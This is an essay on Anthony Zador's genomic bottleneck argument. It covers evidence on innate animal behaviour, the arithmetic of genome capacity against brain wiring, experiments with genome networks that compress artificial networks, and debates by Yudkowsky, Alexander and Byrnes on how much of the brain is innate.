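# Zador's genomic bottleneck argument and its use in debates about evolution and AI

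## Zador's argument, from newborn animals to compressed wiring rules

The genomic bottleneck is the compression of whatever evolution has captured about an animal's behaviour into a genome far too small to list the connections of its brain. The term comes from Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour is inborn, that the genome must carry compressed rules for wiring up a brain, and that engineers who want machines to learn as fast as animals should look for similar rules. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the genome's small size in arguments about how much evolution could have built into the human brain, how complicated a brain-like AI would have to be, and whether human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden jump in what AI systems can do.

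### Genomes, brains and two meanings of "learning"

An animal's genome is its complete DNA sequence, a long chain of chemical units called nucleotides. Each nucleotide carries one of four bases, so it can store two bits of information, enough to specify one of four options. Parents pass copies of the sequence to their offspring, whose cells use it to make proteins and to control when and where they make them. A brain consists of neurons, cells that send electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. A brain's abilities depend largely on which neurons connect and how strongly.

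An artificial neural network is loosely based on this plan. Its units pass numbers to one another through connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. If each of N units connects to every other, the network has about N² weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually. In supervised learning, the data come with the right answers, such as pictures labeled "giraffe". In unsupervised learning, the network learns regularities in unlabeled data. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the network's actions.

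Neuroscientists use "learning" to mean a lasting change in behaviour that results from an animal's own experience, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean any process that extracts statistical regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters. Much of Zador's argument depends on the fact that the second definition does not require the data to come from a single lifetime.

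### Six steps

The argument starts from a puzzle about quantities of data. One network for answering questions about images trained on more than 10⁷ labelled examples. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a child would need a labelled answer every three seconds, day and night, to get as many in her first year. Many AI researchers inferred that children must have a very powerful unsupervised algorithm. Zador went another way:

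1. Many animals act competently too soon after birth to have learned how.
2. Much of their behaviour is therefore innate: it arises from the genome through development, without having to be learned from experience.
3. A mammal's genome is too small to list the connections of its brain.
4. It must therefore encode wiring rules, each of which determines many connections at once.
5. Forcing evolution's discoveries through so small a channel favours generic rules, and generic rules generalise well.
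6. AI researchers should therefore copy innate structure and not rely on better learning algorithms alone.

The first two steps are claims about behaviour, and the next two are about information. The two pairs rest on separate evidence, and a reader could accept either pair without the other.

### How much do newborn animals know?

A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Many animals function well after a million seconds of life (under twelve days) or far less. Zador doubts that even the cleverest unsupervised algorithm could learn much in so little time.

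A young animal that acquires a skill quickly might still have learned it from its parents, which biologists can test by swapping the parents. *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (Metz, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test in two closely related North American species. Adult oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just short of the surface. Deer mice dig one short tunnel to a nest. In the laboratory, one oldfield mouse in five dug a complete burrow at 17 days of age, a week before the usual age of weaning, and escape tunnels appeared from day 19. No deer mouse dug a complete burrow before day 27. The researchers then had each species raise pups of the other. Of the oldfield mice raised by deer mice, 8 of 16 dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own species. Fostered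 deer mice built burrows about as often as unfostered ones (4 of 14 compared with 5 of 20), and none added an escape tunnel.

The mice had little chance to learn in other ways. According to Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, laboratory-born mice dig the burrow typical of their species without ever having touched soil or seen a burrow dug. Breeding experiments also support a genetic basis. Among hybrids that Metz and colleagues bred, 65% of those with an oldfield variant at one place in the genome dug early, compared with 39% of those without it, though the variant explained only about 6% of the variation. Similar tests can also suggest that a difference comes from the environment. Hoekstra and Robinson mention a difference in aggression between island and mainland deer mice that vanished when the offspring of both grew up in the same laboratory.

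The fostering experiment shows that the difference between the two species is genetic, but it does not quite show that each mouse develops its habit without any useful experience. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo raised this kind of objection in 1921, when he complained that belief in instinct led his colleagues to overlook the environmental causes of "supposedly unlearned acts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, 2009). Philosophers still disagree about whether "innate" should mean encoded in the genes, the same in every environment, or something else.

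Recent work on artificial networks has given Kuo's objection a new form. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated such waves and trained transformers on them. Transformers are general-purpose networks, and these began with no built-in assumptions about images. Training only made a network's responses to frames from the same 300 milliseconds more similar and its responses to other frames less similar. After training on up to 160,000 frames, the early layers responded to edges and the later layers to shapes, and units in later layers drew on wider areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have the same three features. Structure present at birth may therefore have been learned before birth.

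At least one animal can do without such a process. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) kept zebrafish larvae in a drug that blocks nerve impulses from 36 hours after fertilisation until day six, the period in which their central nervous system forms. Healthy larvae turn to follow a moving pattern, which helps them hold their place in a stream, and they turn the right way about 97% of the time. After the drug washed out, the treated larvae turned the right way 75 to 90% of the time, and brain imaging showed that the relevant neurons were already tuned. They swam less than half as often as untreated fish, perhaps partly because the treatment had deformed their bodies. Zebrafish larvae are very different from mammals, though, and depriving kittens of sight early in life causes major abnormalities in their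 brains. But even where retinal waves matter, the retina generates them itself, and they contain no information about the particular world the animal will enter. Step 2 holds if "experience" means experience of that world, but if any patterned activity counts, then some of what looks innate has been learned.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate skill. Suppose that members of species X perform at 98% of their mature level at birth, while members of species Y start at 50% and need a month to catch up. If both reach the same mature level, X will outcompete Y, because its members breed sooner and more of them survive the first month. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up that Zador co-wrote, put the idea into an equation:

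p(t+1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it acts correctly, and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. An animal's probability of survival stays the same if it never errs, but falls by a fraction α/2 at every step if it errs half the time. In the simulation, animals with innate skill had displaced the learners after several dozen generations.

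Zador acknowledges that this result depends on the assumption that learners and animals with innate abilities perform equally well once mature. When conditions change within a lifetime, learners can perform better. Evolution can give a fruit-eating animal a tendency to look for trees, but each individual must learn where the fruit groves are. Shuvaev and colleagues add that their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

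Zador wrote in his March 2019 preprint, also titled *A Critique of Pure Learning*, that "much of" an animal's repertoire is present at birth, but changed this to "most animal behavior" in the abstract that appeared in August. "Most" is easy to defend for bees and flies, whose abilities, as Zador told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, "come out of the box". It is harder to defend for mammals, and Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. Many of his mammalian examples combine innate and learned behaviour. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate, but the content of each map comes from the place. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, uses the phrase "innately-guided learning" for a related pattern, in which an animal that falls ill soon after tasting something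 avoids that taste for a long time because it has inherited a readiness to learn exactly that. It is hard to say what percentage of such behaviour is innate, or what the percentage would measure.

### The sum

Step 3 is arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and at two bits each they can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is 750 megabytes, which Zador rounds up to a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. To record where one synapse leads means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list needs

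10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The paper puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than its own figures give. Other counts do pass a million. With the 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron in *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023), the ratio is above three million. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex and arrive at five to six orders of magnitude.

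The exact figure matters little, because no plausible saving would bring the wiring within the genome's capacity. Even if each neuron could reach only its 10,000 nearest neighbours and connected to a thousand of them, the most compact record of all these connections would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, nearly 80,000 times what the genome can hold. The original calculation also understates the problem, because it ignores the strengths of the synapses and assumes that the genome has to specify only the brain.

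In a small enough brain the problem disappears. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, in nearly the same arrangement in every worm of an inbred strain. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes just over 8 bits, so a list of the worm's connections comes to about 58,000 bits. Its genome can hold 2 × 10⁸, more than three thousand times as much. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, while the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons. (That the worm's connections would fit in its genome does not mean that the genome stores them as a list.)

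Later authors often use "genomic bottleneck" for this mismatch in size. Shuvaev and colleagues do, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) does too. In the 2019 paper, the term refers to the compression, and the mismatch is the reason for that compression. "Capacity limit" is a clearer name for the fact that a genome can hold only a limited number of bits.

### What a short rule can specify

If the genome doesn't list every connection, it must encode shorter rules that development can use to produce them. For example, a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours can specify a grid of any size. More complex rules use the molecules on a cell's surface as labels, so that a growing nerve fibre connects to cells with the right label. Development can also repeat one module many times, as neuroscientists have long suspected it does in the neocortex, the sheet of tissue that makes up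 much of a mammal's brain.

Zador sometimes calls these instructions "blueprints", which is a poor comparison. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, that a blueprint does not explain how to build anything, and that it does not allow for the differences that appear even between genetically identical animals in identical conditions. They prefer to compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs something similar. In their comparison, evolution does the compressing and the growing embryo does the reconstructing, and the genome need not describe the physics and chemistry that much of development relies on. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) introduces the term "developmental compression"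 for cases where a cue from another process, or from the environment, replaces one that the genome used to encode. The capacity limit therefore restricts how much information passes through the genes, but the finished brain can contain much more.

So the calculation rules out one hypothesis, that the genome explicitly lists connections that follow no pattern, but the wiring of real brains is full of patterns. A naive encoding of the mouse brain's connections would fill about 10 terabytes. *Constructive connectomics* argues that this overestimates the information needed, because treating the wiring as an arbitrary table allows for far too many possible brains.

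The sum also leaves open how much behaviour is innate. One of Zador's short rules is the instruction to find whichever network plays the board game Go best, given the rules of the game. That one sentence specifies an enormous table of weights, but engineers carry it out through learning, by adjusting a program's weights as it repeatedly plays against itself. A genome that held little besides a good learning rule would therefore satisfy steps 3 and 4 just as well as a genome full of instincts. Someone who believes that the brain learns nearly everything can even cite the sum as support. If the adult brain really contains 10¹⁵ bits of detail and the genome supplied fewer than 10¹⁰, the rest must have come from elsewhere, and experience is the obvious candidate. Zador's answer, in the slides of a talk, *Critique of Pure Learning*, is that the wiring at birth is much less complex than it appears.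 That may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from mice and zebrafish, because the sum is consistent with either view.

### Is the limit useful?

Up to step 4 the small genome is an obstacle. In step 5 it becomes an advantage, through an idea from statistics. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four numbers and continue with 42, or anything else, because four points cannot fix five coefficients. A straight line through the same numbers can only continue with 10. Statisticians call this kind of restriction regularisation, and they use it to keep a model from fitting the accidents of its data. Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity does the same for evolution. A small genome has no room for details that suited only a few ancestors, so the rules it encodes should be widely useful.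 As a hint that this has happened, he notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring although they do different jobs.

Zador thinks the limit on genome size might be "a feature rather than a bug", because our ancestors could have carried more DNA than they did. His evidence is the marbled lungfish, whose genome he gives as more than 40 times the size of ours. He uses this example to answer the possible objection that animals simply had to make do with the genomes they had.

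That does not follow, mainly because a longer genome need not contain more instructions. Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues (2021), in *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, sequenced the Australian lungfish and found a genome about 14 times the size of ours. Around 90% of it is repetitive, much of it copies of mobile elements that spread through DNA by duplicating themselves, and the number of genes is typical of vertebrates. (Their estimate of 43 billion bases is lower than older measurements of 52 and 75 billion for the same species, so the 40-fold figure for its African relative may also be too high.) *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes* attributes the growth to weak selection against the extra DNA. Lungfish are therefore poor evidence that our genome could have stored 40 times as many wiring rules, and even if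 it could, an explicit list would still have been about 15,000 times too long.

A genome may be small for reasons other than better generalisation. Copying DNA takes resources, and harmful mutations accumulate in long stretches where selection does not remove them. Showing that the limit itself helps would require comparing brains that differ only in how much their genomes can hold. No one can do that with animals, but Zador's group has since tried it with artificial networks.

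### "Supervised evolution"

If much of an animal's skill comes from its genome, then the data behind that skill include the lives of its ancestors. Evolution, like learning, extracts regularities from the world, and Zador describes it as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. An animal is then the product of two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which shapes the genome over generations. The inner loop is learning within the animal's lifetime, which starts from the brain its genome has built.

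A network that starts from random weights has not been through the outer loop, so its training has to make up for hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as a childhood. For this reason Zador proposes that "supervised evolution" would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" a name as "supervised learning". This explains much of the opening puzzle, because the network's ten million examples have to do the work of both loops, while the child's few labelled giraffes only have to do the work of one.

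Training adjusts a network's weights directly, whereas evolution can change the brain's connections only through the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* calls evolution a lossy compression algorithm for ancestral experience, meaning that fine detail is permanently lost. What an animal learns changes its synapses, but those changes are lost when it dies, so each generation starts again from the compressed version. Humans can also pass on what they learn through culture, which Zador's slides describe as a way that "breaks the genomic bottleneck". AI engineers can copy every weight of a trained network and continue training from there, as they routinely do after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

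This is a problem for step 6. Zador wants engineers to treat a network's wiring as something to optimise, and he points to the convolutional network as a model, whose design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. He also argues that what people call general intelligence matches human abilities so closely that only a machine with a brain-like structure could achieve it. But if training can do what the outer loop does, engineers might get the structure they need from more training on more data, without discovering a compact set of wiring rules. Pandey and colleagues' transformers are a small example, since training gave them a layered organisation that convolutional networks have by design. Zador himself says that artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution. Animals show that innate structure is one way to make learning fast. Zador's claim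 that AI needs it too was a forecast in 2019, and it was tested in the following years.

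## Tests of the idea in artificial neural networks

Zador's argument requires short wiring rules that can build a brain with particular skills. A rule that connects each neuron to its nearest neighbours is short, but it would not give a spider the ability to spin a web. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for richer rules in artificial networks, where they could measure how well a "newborn" network performs and how many numbers are needed to specify it. They call their method, first posted as a preprint in 2021, the genomic bottleneck algorithm.

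### How the algorithm works

The algorithm uses two kinds of network: a large task network, which performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller genome network, which generates the task network's weights. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair produces all the weights.

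Each label is a string of ten binary digits, which the researchers compare to molecular tags on a cell's surface. For a neuron that receives one pixel of an image, five digits give the pixel's horizontal position and five give its vertical position. Neighbouring positions differ by a single digit, which makes rules based on location easy to find. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible labels, so the labels stay short even for very large networks.

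The network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs. Counting one threshold for each middle and output unit, it has

784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 810 = 636,010 parameters.

The genome network for one layer of weights has 20 inputs (two labels of ten digits), two middle layers of 30 and 10 units, and one output. With its thresholds, that comes to

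(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 parameters.

The total is 1,973 parameters, counting two such networks, a third network with 61 parameters for the middle layer's thresholds, and the ten output thresholds. The compression is 322-fold (636,010 / 1,973).

In principle the algorithm minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀(G) is the error of the task network that genome G generates, before any further training, H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice the researchers fixed the size and reduced the error, by repeating three steps:

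1. Train the task network briefly, starting from random weights in the first round (for the digits, on 10,000 images).
2. Train the genome networks to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the task network's weights with these predictions, and go back to step 1.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the generated network on images not used in training. In deeper networks, the first predictions were so poor that no signal got through all the layers. For these networks, the researchers mixed learned and generated weights, reducing the learned share to e^(−n/20) in round n, which is below 1% by round 100.

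### Competence before training

| Task | Task network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 layers of weights, 636,010 parameters | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| | | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 9 convolutional layers, 1.4 million | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| | | 361× | 56% | 89% |
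| BeamRider, a video game | convolutional and fully connected layers, 3.3 million | 492× | nearly the trained score | about twice the untrained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 3 fully connected layers, 6,092 | 4.9× | close to the trained score | effective, often odd ways of moving |

Networks with random weights score 10% on both image tasks, which is chance level. Results for a second game, Space Invaders, resembled those for BeamRider, where the score held steady at compression of up to about 3,500-fold.

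As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights of the digit network among its connections. Accuracy fell to chance, so the network's skill depended on how the weights were arranged. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than an ordinary one, which suggests that some of the benefit for later learning comes merely from having weights of suitable sizes. With the photographs, the generated network started at a higher accuracy but then improved at the same pace as a random network that had reached the same accuracy. Zador had hoped in 2019 that innate structure would lead to networks "capable of rapid learning", but in this test it only raised the starting accuracy.

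Engineers already knew that trained networks are highly redundant and often work almost as well with 90% of their weights deleted. The algorithm shows by example that a few thousand numbers can specify a large network that is competent from the start. It does not show that DNA works this way, and the researchers say they did not intend it as a realistic model of development. It also achieves far less compression than a brain would need. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, the co-author Alexei Koulakov puts the requirement for the human cortex at 400,000-fold and says, "We haven't reached that level." The required ratio is more than a hundred times the best one in BeamRider. Short labels are not enough to achieve the required compression, because a genome network large enough to read the labels of every cortical neuron might still be too small to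 hold useful rules for connecting them.

### Does compression help with new problems?

Shuvaev and colleagues tested Zador's claim that a small genome favours rules that generalise by moving networks trained on one task to another. In their first attempt, a genome network trained on digits gave no advantage on pictures of clothing, and the network it generated learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. The researchers suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

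Training on photographs gave a better result. A network with random starting weights needed about 20 passes through a set of house-number pictures to learn them. A network that started with all the weights learned from the photographs needed one pass, and so did a network whose starting weights were generated from 92 times fewer numbers. Compression therefore kept the benefit of the transfer but did not improve on copying all the weights. It did improve on copying when the researchers transferred only the early layers, which detect simple visual features. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copied version. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

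In the HalfCheetah task, ordinary training often produced a cheetah that tumbled on its head or slid along on its back, which earned a high score without running. The compressed networks produced normal running. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner because the others had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding. This fits the idea that compression discourages solutions that suit only one environment. However, the network had only about six thousand parameters and was compressed just 4.9-fold, and the main learning curves come from four training runs.

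According to the laboratory, Zador wondered whether the genome's limited capacity could be "the very thing that makes us so smart". These experiments give that idea some support in a few settings. On the original image tasks, though, tightening the limit only lowered accuracy. No experiment shows that a limit as severe as the human genome's would do more good than harm.

### Randomness, selection and growth

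Real development is partly random. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built this randomness into the genome in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, a study from Zador's group. They sorted neurons into types and stored an average weight and a spread for each pair of types, then drew the individual weights at random from these. On digits and photographs, this version did better than the original algorithm at high compression but worse at low compression. Randomness hurt performance in the running task, where the networks reached only about 45% of an ordinary network's score even with no compression. But when the researchers drew 100 networks from one genome to control a simulated four-legged "ant", some coped much better than others when the ant's legs were unusually long. Such variety makes it more likely that some members of a population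 will survive a change in conditions.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, an independent group, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), applied the method to memory. They trained networks to read a stream of ones and zeros and report, for example, whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. A genome network generated the connections between identical modules. Learning those connections directly took more parameters as the task got harder, while the genome network hardly grew. With small modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than those learned directly. Some of this difference may be due to the disturbances having the same absolute size for both kinds of network, although their weights differed in scale. Some genome networks were slow to start learning, depending on their initial weights. The group also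 trained the networks' output connections on the task, so the study supports the claim that short rules can specify useful wiring more than the claim that a network can be competent at birth.

A more basic objection is that the original algorithm lets learned changes be inherited. Each round of training adjusts the task network's weights, and the genome networks then learn to reproduce them, as if a mouse's experience could rewrite its DNA. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. But they argue that the net effect resembles ordinary evolution, since selection can gradually make a behaviour innate if animals that learn it quickly survive more often.

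Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed the Lamarckian step. They let each network learn, selected the best learners, and gave the offspring the weights their parents had been born with, plus small random changes. Their results were almost the opposite of Shuvaev's. After 2,000 generations, networks for balancing a pole were no better at birth than untrained ones. In a task that involved matching items such as "canary" to their attributes, 4,000 generations of selection did not improve initial performance but cut the training needed from 1,597 passes to 148. So evolution can favour quick learning without producing innate skill, at least in small networks with these settings.

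Reviewers at eLife called this evidence incomplete and pointed to earlier work with very similar methods. One also objected that the offspring inherit every weight, which no genome could carry. The experiment therefore has a more realistic form of inheritance than Shuvaev's but no capacity limit. A 2021 model by Stöckl and colleagues, on which Lachi's group built, combined more realistic inheritance with a capacity limit by using an evolutionary search to find wiring rules for types of neuron.

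Another way to make the experiment more biological is to grow the network. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated development from a single stem cell, using gene-regulation rules derived from mouse data, and obtained a circuit of 85 neurons. The circuit recognised digits at chance level before training and at about 90% after one pass through the training images. Ordinary networks often do as well on this easy task, so the fast learning is weak evidence for special wiring. The starting score is more informative because it shows that rules that produce brain-like tissue do not by themselves produce skill at a task they were not selected for.

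### Zador's forecasts, seven years on

Zador made several claims about artificial intelligence in 2019 but set no dates. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in "language, reasoning, common sense", and that merely scaling up current methods did not appear likely to produce the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or even a spider. He thought engineers should aim for mouse-level intelligence first, after which human intelligence might be "only a small step away". He also held that only a machine structured like a brain could match what people do.

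Large language models now far surpass a four-year-old in language and reasoning, without first having acquired the abilities of a mouse. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) grant that such models pass medical licensing exams and write working software. Most are transformers, like the networks in Pandey's study. In an interview with Paul Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador called transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of neuroscience-inspired AI, because he sees very little in them that resembles a brain. By his own description, then, machines quite unlike brains acquired abilities that he had thought would require a brain-like structure. However, the 2026 paper traces the attention mechanism in transformers to a principle of the cortex, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the interview.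 Zador was right to suspect that language and reason might be "relatively easy to achieve", but wrong to think that they would need an animal's abilities as a foundation.

Language models generalise widely without a genomic bottleneck in Zador's sense. Engineers copy all of a pretrained network's weights into the next stage of training and into every working copy, a practice Zador contrasted with genetic inheritance in 2019. Compression through such a bottleneck is therefore not necessary for language, though it might still make training cheaper or the results more robust.

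Pretraining may supply much of what Zador thought was missing. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was new, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* reported that he was "very impressed" by it but wanted to focus on what it lacked, which the article said was a genome. Zador and colleagues still compare training from random weights to building an organism from a random genome. That comparison fits the beginning of pretraining, but not the later stages.

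Zador's doubts about physical skill have held up better. In 2019 he wrote that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. The May 2026 draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes the most capable robot in a typical household as a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, and says that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The draft was written by researchers arguing for more work in their own field, and price and safety also affect which robots households own. Even so, AI's physical skills lag far behind its use of language. The draft does concede that scaling "may well continue to produce gains", but maintains that scaling alone is unlikely to give AI physical competence, the ability to keep learning after training, or an animal's efficiency.

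The paper compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the energy used by a 20-watt brain, which is about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, or one part in 14,000. This overstates the brain's advantage in efficiency. Zador himself argued in 2019 that training a network has to do the work of evolution as well as of a lifetime, so the comparison leaves out most of the energy that went into producing the brain. It also ignores that engineers can copy trained weights as often as they like. Zador and colleagues expect that in five to ten years there will be methods for generating structured starting points to replace random weights, and that networks that organise themselves from genome-like programs will take ten to twenty years.

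## What a genome that small could contain

Zador's sum compares the brain's wiring with the capacity of the whole genome, as though every base were available for building a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has tried to estimate the part that actually does that job. In an online conversation, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why most children who are punished for stealing come to dislike stealing, when they could simply learn not to get caught, and whether an AI would do the same. (Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger.) Yudkowsky began with 750 megabytes, assumed that 90% of the genome is junk, and assumed that a tenth of the rest wires the brain:

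750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB

An adult brain contains far more than 7.5 megabytes of information. According to Yudkowsky, the rest builds up as the wiring rules run and the child opens its eyes, learns to move and later learns to read. But anything innate has to fit within that limit.

### How firm is the estimate?

Yudkowsky's first assumption agrees well with current genomics. Most mutations to a base that matters are harmful, and selection removes them, so the base changes more slowly over evolution than a useless one. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) used this test to reach the estimate in their title, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a later comparison of 240 mammals raised the figure to at least 11.6%, or 332 million bases. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects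 of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, instead used variation among living people and inferred that about 7–9% of mutations outside the protein-coding genes are harmful.

The main exception is the ENCODE project, which called 80% of the genome functional because it counted any base with measurable biochemical activity, such as being copied into RNA. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, put estimates based on selection at 3–15% and point out that half to two-thirds of the genome consists of inactivated mobile elements. Biologists still disagree about how much of the remaining DNA has an undiscovered use, but biochemical activity alone is poor evidence that a sequence carries instructions.

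There is no comparable evidence for the second assumption, that a tenth of the functional DNA specifies the brain's wiring. That fraction may not have a definite value, because neurons rely on many of the same genes as other cells. The table gives the result for different values of both assumptions.

| Functional share of the genome | If 1% of that wires the brain | If 10% does | If 50% does |
|---|---|---|---|
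| 3% (lowest estimate from selection) | 0.2 MB | 2.3 MB | 11 MB |
| 10% (Yudkowsky) | 0.8 MB | 7.5 MB | 38 MB |
| 15% (highest estimate from selection) | 1.1 MB | 11 MB | 56 MB |
| 80% (ENCODE) | 6 MB | 60 MB | 300 MB |

All of these are upper limits, because they count two full bits for every functional base. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assume that only 40% of mutations at a functional site are harmful. If so, many sites would work with more than one base and hold less than two bits. The 7.5 megabytes could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even the largest figure in the table is less than a millionth of the 460 terabytes needed to list every connection in the brain.

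### A grown mind or source code?

Alexander asked whether engineers could find out how evolution produced human morality and build an AI the same way. Yudkowsky thought not, at least with anything like current methods. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce an error score called the loss. He said no choice of loss would turn a very large network into something like an evolved human "with 7.5MB of brain-wiring information and a childhood".

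Part of his reason is that evolution, unlike gradient descent, works on a compact set of rules and builds each new ability from parts that already exist. He suggests that empathy arose this way. Our ancestors already predicted other people by running their own brains in a kind of pretend mode. A simple extra circuit that made them feel what they were simulating would have helped them do favours and build goodwill.

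He also thinks that upbringing mostly selects from existing options. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but a species without the genes for that response will not grow the same coat when exposed to cold. An animal that grows fur only when it is cold needs more innate machinery than one that always grows it. On this view, punishing an AI for stealing would not have the effect it has on a child, because the AI lacks the innate machinery for that response.

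Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied that Yudkowsky had misread Alexander's proposal. Under the proposal, engineers would write the 7.5 megabytes rather than have gradient descent discover them. Engineers already write the code that sets up a network and its training. Byrnes expects the genome's contribution to consist of learning algorithms, the large-scale architecture, settings such as learning rates, the reward function, and smaller items such as reflexes and the control of heart rate. At 40 characters a line, 7.5 megabytes is about 190,000 lines of code, well within a programming team's capacity.

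Byrnes is right that gradient descent need not find what people can write by hand, but they have to know what to write. Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that neuroscientists cannot explain how wiring rules give rise to empathy, and that knowing this would not solve his problems with AI. How hard it would be to work out the code depends on how much of the brain's competence evolution specified directly and how much each brain learns.

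### Which parts of the brain start out useless?

Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that the output of this part of the brain helps the animal no more often than chance until the animal has learned something. An artificial network with random weights starts out this way, and so does any memory system, since an animal cannot recall what it has not stored.

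Byrnes's "Learning Subsystem" consists of the cortex, the striatum (a region beneath the cortex that is involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum another 10%. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem", work from birth. They run reflexes and instincts and supply the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

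This differs from a blank slate because the learning parts have innate learning rules and an innate large-scale layout. They may even contribute to behaviour that people would call instinctive. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, a bird inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but no instructions for singing one, and learns how by trial and error.

If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce every useful thing an animal does before it has learned anything, and some of his evidence fits this. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. According to a 2023 review he cites, the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head or limb movements. Byrnes admits that evidence from newborns is hard to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and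 learning may begin in the womb. Pandey and colleagues trained networks on simulated retinal waves, showing how learning from scratch could produce a visual system like a newborn's.

A second argument is based on how similar the cortex looks throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. One learning algorithm could acquire these skills from different inputs, just as transformers can learn to produce text, images or music. Byrnes cannot see how areas running much the same algorithm could do such different things without learning. Neuroscientists dispute how uniform the cortex is, and one map divides it into 180 areas. Byrnes regards the differences between areas as variations in the settings and connections of a single algorithm.

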